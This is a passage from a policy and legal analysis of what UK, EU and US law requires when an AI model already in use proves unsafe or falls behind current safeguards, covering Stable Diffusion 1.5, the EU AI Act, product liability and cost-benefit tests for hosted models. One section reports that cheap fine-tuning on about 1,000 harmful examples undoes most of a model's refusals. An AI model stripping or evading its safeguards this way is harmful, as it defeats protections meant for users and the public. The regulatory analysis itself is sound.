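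Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, a child-safety organisation, suggested in 2023 that platforms could use hashes to track misused models, as they already do for abuse images. An exact hash would identify an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 but miss a converted or fine-tuned one, because any change to the file changes the hash. Platforms would therefore also need looser methods of comparing weights.

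The withdrawal could not stop people from using the model. Copies on private computers carried on working, and so did the derived models.

Reports of AI-generated abuse images have continued to rise. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures can't measure the effect of Runway's decision, because they don't show which models offenders used and they partly depend on how actively the IWF searches. But they give no sign that the wider problem was shrinking.

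### Safer versions and the users who stayed behind

Stability AI took over development after version 1.5. It told IEEE Spectrum that it had added "robust safeguards" to later models, including filtered training data. O'Brien and Hadero reported that harmful images were much harder to create with the newer versions. But the Stanford report found that version 1.5 was still "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery", partly because users disliked the more heavily filtered versions.

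The new safeguards had removed what those users wanted. Hugging Face encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, a version that suppresses inappropriate images, but it had the same drawback for those users.

Many people had harmless reasons to keep using version 1.5. It can run on a home computer, and DeepInfra called it the most widely used Stable Diffusion model. Thousands of derived models depended on it, so artists and software makers who switched might have lost tools they relied on. The model was still useful to them, although the uploader of the 2026 archive copy described it as several generations out of date.

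The IEEE Spectrum article argued that such uses do not justify keeping the model available. It held that even harmless pictures from the model revictimise the children whose images were used to train it. It called for platforms to remove every model known to have been trained on abuse material, and every model capable of producing it, unless the developer had rebuilt the model without that material. The first rule would cover Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the second could cover many general-purpose image models, depending on how easily a model must produce such material to count as capable.

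Openness also made the problem possible to discover, because LAION had published LAION-5B and Thiel could examine it. Thiel suspected that models with secret training data had similar problems to varying degrees, and regretted that developers of some newer models, including later versions of Stable Diffusion, had disclosed less about their training data.

### New laws on abuse-image tools

A law can apply to people a developer has no power over, including those who hold private copies. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which became law on 29 April, creates an offence in England and Wales of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", defined as a program, file or service "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. People have a defence if they prove that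 they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that the item was a CSA image-generator.

The offence probably does not cover an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says the offence targets offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images and "will not criminalise AI developers". But the Act contains no general exemption for developers, so their protection depends mainly on how courts interpret "made or adapted for use".

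Keeping a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that someone has adapted to produce abuse images, however, would be a crime even on a computer that never connects to the internet. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum's contributors that it would wait for evidence of misuse. Under the Act, a hosting company would be protected from liability for a user's upload only if it did not know that the model fell within the offence and removed it promptly on finding out.

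The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, according to the official copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The law firm DWF's briefing, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says that only some parts of the Act came into force on 29 June. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on separate offences covering "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images.

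The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to possess these generators for testing. The UK government explained in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that developers could not legally test whether their models would produce abuse images, because creating such images is a crime. Developers who added a safeguard against these images therefore could not legally check directly that it worked.

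The US Federal Trade Commission had already made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data. 404 Media counted five such cases by December 2023, including one over children's voice recordings. Such an order can make a company destroy its own copy of a model, but it does not bind others who have already downloaded the weights.

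## What does the law require when a model already on the market falls short?

A model already in use can fall short in two ways. It may prove unsafe, for instance because users discover that it will explain how to make a pathogen. Or it may be as safe as it was at launch but lack better safeguards that developers have since invented. The British ALARP duty covers both situations, because owners must keep comparing old plant with current good practice. EU and US law deals mainly with products that prove unsafe. It seldom requires a developer to add a safeguard just because a better one exists, though some recent European rules on image generators come close to requiring this.

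### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a finished product such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. A system can count as high-risk if organisations use it for certain sensitive decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, or if it helps keep people safe in a regulated product such as a lift.

The European Commission's *Article 20* page sets out what providers must do when a high-risk AI system breaches the EU AI Act. The provider is usually the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name. If it has reason to think the system breaches the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate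 the causes and inform the authorities.

This duty applies only when a system breaches the Act, so a company whose recruitment tool still complies does not have to replace it when a rival launches a fairer one. But the Act's requirements take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a very outdated system might eventually stop complying.

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a company sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards. A provider could therefore avoid the new requirements for years by keeping an old design largely unchanged, much as the US Clean Air Act let owners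 keep old power stations running. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### Restricting or recalling a general-purpose model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

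Under the EU AI Act, most developers of general-purpose models only have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of this requires a new safeguard. The safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must keep assessing and reducing the risks for as long as the model is in use. The European Commission confirms that these duties also apply to developers of open-source models in this class.

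The European Commission can ask a developer to meet its documentation and copyright duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. It may discuss the problem with the developer first and make any safety commitments the developer offers legally binding. Although the Act calls these "requests", the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

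The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still need good evidence, because EU law requires it to act proportionately and the developer could challenge the decision in court.

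The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return, its removal from service or its disabling. It does not define recall for models. If courts read the word the same way there, the developer of an open-weight model might comply by seriously trying to get people to stop using their copies, even if many refused.

The 2026 amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It now supervises most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms such as X. It can order their providers to comply by a deadline, and can withdraw or recall a system. It can also charge a provider that disobeys up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

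### Models released before August 2025

Developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. The 2026 amendments left this deadline unchanged.

The deadline will hardly matter for some hosted models. OpenAI, for example, plans to close the last public versions of GPT-4o almost seven months before they would have to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days too late to qualify for the extra time.

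Older open-weight models raise a harder problem. Meta published the largest version of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and said training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold for systemic risk. By August 2027, Meta will presumably need a way to keep reducing the risks of a model that people will have been copying for three years.

The Commission's guidelines exempt some developers of these older models from retraining them or making them unlearn data. The exemption applies if:

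- it is not possible to retrain or unlearn for things the developer did in the past;
- some of the information about the training data is unavailable; or
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The exemption's last condition concerns the burden of recovering information about the training data, so a developer could not rely on it merely because retraining would be expensive. The developer must also explain its reasons in its copyright policy and its summary of the training data, which suggests the Commission was thinking mainly of copyright and transparency. The guidelines contain no similar exemption from the duty to reduce systemic risk.

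In any case, the guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote for the Commission. Its safety commitments, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out, apply only to models with systemic risk.

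A company that signs must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that attackers bypass. If a model's risk is unacceptable or soon will be, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must then add safeguards and reassess the risk before proceeding.

The Code also covers models that are merely less safe than they could be. Samwald and colleagues write that taking appropriate measures "will often require" at least matching the state of the art, unless a less advanced measure can conclusively rule out the risk. The company must review its overall safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if its safeguards are becoming much less effective. A company still protecting a hosted model with an outdated classifier would therefore need to justify doing so.

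But the Code does not require a company to retrofit a model whenever a better safeguard appears. A company must update its safety report on a model if something seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. The Code's examples include serious incidents and better testing methods, but not better safeguards. The six-monthly report updates cover only a company's most capable models, so they can stop covering an older model just as its safeguards start to become outdated.

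For open-weight models, most of the useful commitments come before release. Safeguards must resist attacks such as fine-tuning well enough for the way the company plans to distribute the model. One suggested measure is to keep the weights private at first. After release, the company could usually tighten the licence only for new users.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission expects them to explain how their measures meet the Act's requirements, for example by comparing those measures with the Code. It warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

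### New safeguards for image generators already in use

The 2026 amendments include one clear requirement to retrofit. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of older ones had until 2 December to comply. Users of an open-weight model can often switch the marking off.

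A new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent, also took effect on 2 December. It covers systems designed for that purpose, and general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical changes and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The provider must be able to correct misuse as well as prevent it.

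According to the introduction to the amending EU regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A filter that was adequate in 2026 could therefore become inadequate as better ones appear. This standard is the closest the AI Act comes to the British duty to keep up with good practice.

It is less certain how far the ban applies to older systems. It prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it for this purpose, and a provider might argue that it did the first two before December. The exemption for older high-risk systems does not protect them from the Act's bans, which suggests that legislators did not intend to exempt systems from the bans because of their age. If a user gets round the safeguards, the provider must respond in a way that is reasonable given how it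 released the system, including through "open-source releases". For example, xAI could put a better filter on Grok's image tools for everyone, whereas the developer of an open-weight generator might be able to offer only a safer version and a warning.

### Liability for a missing update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 law still governs earlier ones. Under the new Directive, injured people can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury or loss, though courts may presume some of this in technically complex cases. Software counts as a product whether users install it or reach it over a network.

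Under the Directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" and supplying them was within its control. The Directive does not require companies to provide updates, but a company that fails to supply a necessary safety update may have to pay for the resulting harm. The Cyber Resilience Act will require security updates for many products.

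A product is not defective solely because the manufacturer or anyone else later releases a better product or update. Suppose a company launches a chatbot in 2027 and a successor in 2028 that is better at recognising users at risk of suicide. The successor alone does not make the first chatbot defective. But if the company learns that the first chatbot encourages self-harm and does nothing, an injured user could argue that the company failed to maintain the safety people are entitled to expect.

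The company's control over the product also affects the date at which a court judges it. For a hosted model, the court can consider what people were entitled to expect long after launch, because the developer still runs it. An open-weight model arguably leaves the developer's control when someone downloads it. But the Directive counts the ability to supply updates as control, and most developers could publish a safer version. They have some protection, because according to the Directive's introduction, a manufacturer should not be liable if the owner fails to install an update the manufacturer supplied.

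The Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model would probably be exempt, but a company that puts it in a paid product could be liable for its defects. Large companies may find it hard to show that their open-weight models fall outside commercial activity. Llama's licence also forbids certain uses, so the model may not count as free and open-source software.

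### Warnings and recalls in the United States

In the United States, sellers' duties after a sale come largely from state court decisions. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarised them in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The Restatement is influential, but each state decides whether to follow it.

Under section 10, a seller can be liable for failing to warn customers about a danger after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. This requires that:

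- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk;
- the seller can identify the people who need the warning and reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk;
- the warning can reach them, and they can act on it; and
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

A hosted developer can usually meet the middle two conditions by messaging its account holders. The developer of an open-weight model often has no list of users, so giving up control of the model may free it from the duty to warn, even though it could post a notice on the download page with little effort.

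Section 11 is much more lenient about recalls. A seller is liable for not recalling a product only if it fails to act reasonably after volunteering to carry out a recall or after a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires one. The Restatement's commentary argues that if every safety improvement created a duty to recall older products, manufacturers would face "incalculable costs" whenever they tried to make their products safer. Britain's gross disproportion test addresses the same concern.

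Courts have not settled how far these rules apply to AI. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal trial court in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the chatbot service Character.AI to proceed. The court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design.

### Can a later safeguard count as evidence?

A developer might hesitate to add a safeguard because it could look like an admission that the model had been unsafe. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence reduces that risk. If a company makes a product safer after an injury, the injured person cannot use the improvement to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. They can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes that.

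The rule covers only measures taken after the injury. Suppose an older model's answer leads to an injury in June. If the developer adds a classifier to that model in July, the classifier cannot be used to prove that the model was defective. But if the developer had added the classifier to its newest model in March and left the older one unprotected, the rule would not apply, and the classifier could help show that a safer design was available. A developer that improves only its latest model may therefore strengthen later claims against it over its older ones.

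Courts usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available when the seller supplied the product. That test is easier to apply to a car than to a hosted model, which the developer supplies continuously. States also differ on whether to admit evidence of later improvements. California, for instance, allows it in cases that don't depend on negligence.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one.

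California's SB 53 does not let the state order a recall or demand a particular safeguard. Its effect on older models depends mostly on the developer's framework. If the developer promised there to add new safeguards to models already in use, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise. Otherwise, the developer can leave an old model as it is.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, which relies on disclosure.

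### What each law can demand

| Law or code | What triggers it | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The system breaches the Act | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall it | The same, for the provider of the finished system |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious risk or a breach of the Act | Reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The same, but a recall depends on people who hold copies |
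| Code of Practice, for companies that sign | The risk is unacceptable or soon will be | Add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The same, with robust safeguards before release |
| AI Act, ban on abusive image systems | Safeguards are not reasonable and adequate | Match the state of the art and correct misuse | The same, but corrections need only be reasonable for an open release |
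| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect causes harm | Pay compensation, including for a missing safety update | Pay compensation, unless the release was non-commercial open source or the user ignored an update |
| US state product law, as the Restatement describes it | The seller learns, or should learn, of a substantial risk | Warn users; recall only if the government orders it or the seller volunteers | Warn users if the developer can identify and reach them |
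| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, or a duty to publish | Report incidents and publish a safety framework | The same |

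## When does an update turn an AI model into a new product?

Under EU law, an update that the provider did not plan for can make a high-risk AI system legally new if it affects the system's compliance or changes the system's purpose. The provider must then assess the system again, perhaps under newer and stricter rules. Under the separate rules for general-purpose models, a developer that retrains its own model does not create a new one.

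The cost of a new assessment can discourage safety improvements. Suppose a company sells an old recruitment tool that is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules. A fairer scoring model would cost €50,000 to install, but installing it would end the exemption, and complying with the Act would cost another €400,000. The company may leave the tool as it is. The €400,000 would also pay for testing and human oversight that the old tool may lack, but if the company does nothing, applicants get neither these nor the fairer model. Owners of old American power stations faced a similar choice, because a major modification could end their exemption from pollution rules.

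### What counts as a substantial modification?

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment even if the system stays with its current user, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page.

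*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. Routine retraining on the past year's applications is harder to classify. It might slightly shift the tool's accuracy between demographic groups.

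The Act's definition does not specify whether a change that only makes a system safer "affects" its compliance. Schnurr includes new filters, different safety thresholds and unlearning among the changes that could alter a system's risks. But under the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, a modified product is new only if the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. A filter that only blocks harmful answers would usually not make the model a new product, but one that sometimes hid a correct medical warning might.

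Under the Blue Guide, a provider that substantially modifies a product does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines "substantial modification" much as the AI Act does, but is clearer about safety improvements. According to its introduction, a security update that reduces cyber risk without changing the product's purpose is not a substantial modification. The AI Act would discourage fewer upgrades if the Commission interpreted it the same way.

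### Planning changes in advance

A provider can avoid some reassessments by planning changes at the initial assessment. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. The general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so a provider could argue that the same applies to updates it makes itself.

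The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more formal version called a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the device. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the intended changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

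For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it for new scanners. The plan might allow the company to release an update only if the retrained software still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans.

The FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. Under the AI Act, providers of most systems for sensitive uses, including recruitment, carry out their own conformity assessments. A provider could therefore write a very broad plan and approve it without an outside check.

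A provider can specify the tests that any future safeguard must pass, even though it cannot yet describe the safeguard itself. For example, a plan for a chatbot's filter could require each new version to catch at least as many dangerous requests as the last and to block no more than 1% of a set of harmless ones. The provider could then respond quickly to a new jailbreak.

A planned change to one AI system can still cause problems in another that relies on it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a second system uses that estimate to decide when to alert nurses. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system may then work less well, even though nobody has changed it, because its provider tested it with the old risk estimates.

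### How older systems lose their exemption

Older high-risk systems lose their exemption if their design changes significantly after the high-risk rules take effect, in December 2027 at the earliest. The European Union explained in its 2026 amendments that the provider must then comply fully, which includes carrying out a conformity assessment.

The AI Act's original introduction treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an exempt system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so its provider would have no assessment in which it planned the change. The exception for planned changes may therefore be least available for the oldest systems, which often most need improving.

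Only changes made after the deadline end the exemption, so providers have a reason to bring safety work forward to 2027. After the deadline, they have a reason to put off large improvements and make only small ones.

### Many small updates

As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines include criteria for judging changes and lists of examples of changes that do and don't count, like the existing ones for medical software. Routine updates should normally not count, because too broad a definition would discourage companies from improving their systems.

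Schnurr also suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. For example, ten updates that each lower a recruitment tool's accuracy for older applicants by half a percentage point would together lower it by five points. British nuclear operators look for similar accumulated changes in the safety reviews they carry out every ten years. Schnurr accepts that the check would add to companies' work.

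The paper also recommends aligning the definitions in different EU laws, so that a company need not assess the same update in several ways, and clarifying when companies can test new versions on real users. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which contributed to the project and would benefit from a narrow definition, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions. The periodic check would make a narrow definition harder to exploit.

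### When another company makes the change

Under Article 25, a company that buys a high-risk system can become its provider by putting its own name on the system or substantially modifying it. A company also becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes the system high-risk. A customer that wants a new safeguard may therefore prefer to wait for the original provider to add it.

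The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it must share technical documentation and known failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. It does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

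Experts disagree about how easily a company can become a provider by accident. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a human resources department becomes a provider as soon as it screens a few applicants with ChatGPT, even if people check the results. Schnurr thinks it is less clear when staff only use a chatbot to summarise CVs, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

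### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

General-purpose models need a different test because they have no conformity assessment to use as a baseline. A downstream modifier (someone who alters another developer's released model) becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes this as the core test in the Commission's guidelines. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

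For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A safety update that takes 10²² operations uses about 0.03% of the original training compute, so a company could make a thousand such updates before reaching the threshold. Under Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions about chips, one update would cost about $33,000 and reaching the threshold would cost about $33 million, so few companies would cross it by accident.

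The Commission provides fallback figures for modifiers who can't be expected to know or estimate how much computing was used to train the original model, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these figures as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

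| What the modifier knows about the original model | Where the line falls |
|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train | 10²⁵ operations |
| It has systemic risk, but its training compute is unknown | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| It has no systemic risk, and its training compute is unknown | About 3.3 × 10²² operations |

A company whose update turns an AI model into a new product has duties only for its modification. The European Commission expects it to document its changes and any new training data, not the whole model.

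The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any later training by the developer, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing it uses. In an earlier consultation, the Commission's AI Office had suggested using the rule to distinguish a developer's new models from new versions of its existing ones. Under the final guidelines, a developer can retrain its model to refuse dangerous requests more often without creating a new model. The developer's existing duties continue after the upgrade, even if it calls the work routine maintenance.

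### Cheap changes that remove safeguards

The main weakness of the one-third rule is that a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous. In the TRACE experiments, 1,000 harmful examples at most were enough to undo most of a model's refusals. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 400 billion weights on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each:

**6 × 400 billion weights × 1 million tokens = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations**

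If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, this is less than one four-millionth of the amount needed to cross the threshold. A larger model might need more examples, but the update would still fall far below the threshold.

The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission says it will always need to assess individual cases, so it could still treat a company that strips out safeguards as a provider. But it also says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. A company far below that threshold would have good reason to think it was not a provider.

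Hacker and Holweg point out that this could leave nobody responsible for assessing the new danger. If a company fine-tuned a powerful model on hate speech, the original developer would not have made the change, and the company might not count as a provider.

They propose a hybrid test that keeps the one-third line but adds "consequence scanning", a structured search for ways a change could cause harm. A modifier would become a provider if its change crossed the line or the scan found a major new risk. The table applies the two tests to changes made by other companies to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

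| Change | Provider under the one-third rule? | Provider under the hybrid test? |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the model to ordinary company documents | No | No |
| Fine-tuning it on carefully chosen industrial data | No | Usually not |
| Fine-tuning it on hate speech | No | Yes |
| Changing its weights to remove refusals | No | Yes |
| Training it for another 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Yes, unless strong evidence shows otherwise |

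The hybrid test focuses on the danger a change creates, which the amount of computing measures poorly. But "major risk" is much harder to define than a one-third computing threshold, and small companies may struggle to carry out a reliable scan. Hacker and Holweg also extend Article 25 from high-risk systems to general-purpose models by analogy, and they accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether this is right.

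Their test would usually treat safety updates as minor, because a change counts as minor if it reduces the risks most relevant to the model's purpose and worsens only one other risk. However, they think reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, which developers often use to improve safety, should generally count as a substantial change unless tests show that the risks remain stable. A company that used this method to make someone else's model safer would therefore need test evidence to avoid becoming a provider.

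### Who is liable for a modified model?

A company that modifies an AI model can also be liable under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Hacker and Holweg explain that it becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. It is not liable for defects in parts that its modification did not affect.

Investigators could work out who caused a harmful answer by putting the same question to the original model. The modifier is probably responsible if only the modified version gives the answer, but the original developer is liable if the original model often gives it too. Both may be liable if the modification made an existing problem worse. Developers therefore have good reason to keep an unaltered copy of each model they release.

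Hacker and Holweg want every new provider under the AI Act to count as a new manufacturer under the Directive. But the Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a company that stays below the one-third compute threshold could still be liable as a manufacturer. For instance, a company that used little compute to remove a chatbot's suicide safeguards and sold the chatbot might have no new duties under the AI Act but still have to compensate a user who was injured as a result.

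The original developer remains liable for defects caused by its own substantial modifications. Each substantial modification also restarts the period for bringing claims, which is normally ten years. This could make a cautious company slightly less willing to upgrade an old model, but the company also risks liability if it withholds a necessary safety update.

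## When should the developer of a hosted model upgrade, restrict or withdraw it?

Under the ALARP test for existing plant, the developer of a hosted model would have to add a new safeguard unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. If the full safeguard cost too much by that standard, the developer would have to look for a cheaper improvement, such as restricting a feature. If the risk was intolerable, the developer would have to stop the service. No regulator has applied the test to a hosted model, so this is an analogy from guidance for factories and nuclear sites.

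### Comparing the model with current good practice

The developer would first compare the old model's safeguards with current good practice. ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Codes of practice approved by a regulator come first, followed by regulators' guidance, other written standards and finally unwritten industry practice. Britain has no approved code for chatbots, so a developer would have to rely mainly on guidance from industry bodies and on what its competitors do.

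Competitors' practice is hard to determine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that there is little evidence of how well the safeguards work in real use. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes the lack of evidence partly to the pace of releases, which leaves little time for realistic tests. It also reports that developers commonly combine several safeguards because each has limitations. An old model that relied only on its training to refuse dangerous requests would therefore probably fall short of common practice, though one with last year's classifier and working account checks might meet it.

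Once a safeguard counts as good practice, a developer could not reject it based on a calculation alone. Calculations matter more for newer safeguards that only a few developers use.

Matching good practice may not be enough either. Where a single event could harm many people, HSE expects duty-holders to ask what else would reduce the risk. It also gives sound engineering more weight than arguments that an accident is unlikely. A model that could help someone make a pathogen seems to pose this kind of risk, so its developer would have to look for safeguards beyond those its competitors use.

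### Listing and costing the options

ONR wants duty-holders to start with the safest option and to consider partial measures and combinations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards usually put inherently safe design first, then guards, then warnings to users. For a language model, inherently safe design might mean filtering the training data, which a developer cannot do after launch. The nearest equivalent is to move users to a newer model trained on filtered data. Classifiers and account checks are closer to guards.

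The developer would then estimate the cost of each option over the model's remaining life, including extra computing, engineers' time and any profit lost when customers leave. If it has already built a classifier for its newest model, it would count only the cost of adapting that classifier to the old one.

### A classifier for a model with six months left

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer plans to retire a model in six months. A new classifier would cost £2 million to adapt and £0.5 million a month to run, and would avert £0.4 million of expected harm a month. The developer could instead switch off one risky feature, which would cost £1 million in lost business and avert half as much harm.

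| | Add the classifier | Switch off the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over six months | £5 million | £1 million |
| Expected harm averted | £2.4 million | £1.2 million |
| Most the developer must spend (F = 10) | £24 million | £12 million |
| Most the developer must spend (F = 2) | £4.8 million | £2.4 million |
| Must the developer do it if F = 10? | Yes | Only until the classifier is ready |
| Must the developer do it if F = 2? | No | Yes |

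With a disproportion factor of 2, the classifier fails the test by only £0.2 million. The developer still has to switch off the feature. Switching it off would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit test, because it averts £1.2 million of harm at a cost of £1 million.

Nobody has decided which of these two rules of thumb suits AI. HSE is more cautious about events that could harm many people, which suggests a factor near 10 for a model with dangerous knowledge of biology and perhaps 2 for one that occasionally gives bad tax advice.

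The estimate of harm matters at least as much as the factor. If the classifier averted only £0.04 million of harm a month, the developer could refuse to add it even with a factor of 10, because the ceiling would be £2.4 million. If it averted £1 million a month, the developer would have to add it even with a factor of 2. ONR expects analysts to test how far their conclusions depend on uncertain figures like these. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that developers could compare the upper end of their estimate, instead of the average, with a risk limit. A developer that used the upper end here would often have to act on weaker evidence.

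The developer should also consider withdrawing the old model early. Suppose the old model earns a profit of £1.5 million a month, or £9 million over six months, and the developer has a newer model that already uses the classifier. If two-thirds of that business would move to the newer model, closing the old one now would cost the developer £3 million. That is below the £4.8 million ceiling, so the developer would have to close the old model early even though it could refuse to adapt the classifier. The owner of a power station seldom has this option, because a replacement takes years to build. But the developer would also have to count any harm to people who depend on the old model, as some GPT-4o users said they did.

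### If the developer postpones retirement

The next table shows how the classifier's cost and benefit change with the retirement date.

| Months left | Cost | Expected harm averted | Ceiling if F = 2 | Must the developer add it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £3.5 million | £1.2 million | £2.4 million | No |
| 6 | £5 million | £2.4 million | £4.8 million | No |
| 7 | £5.5 million | £2.8 million | £5.6 million | Yes |
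| 12 | £8 million | £4.8 million | £9.6 million | Yes |
| 18 | £11 million | £7.2 million | £14.4 million | Yes |

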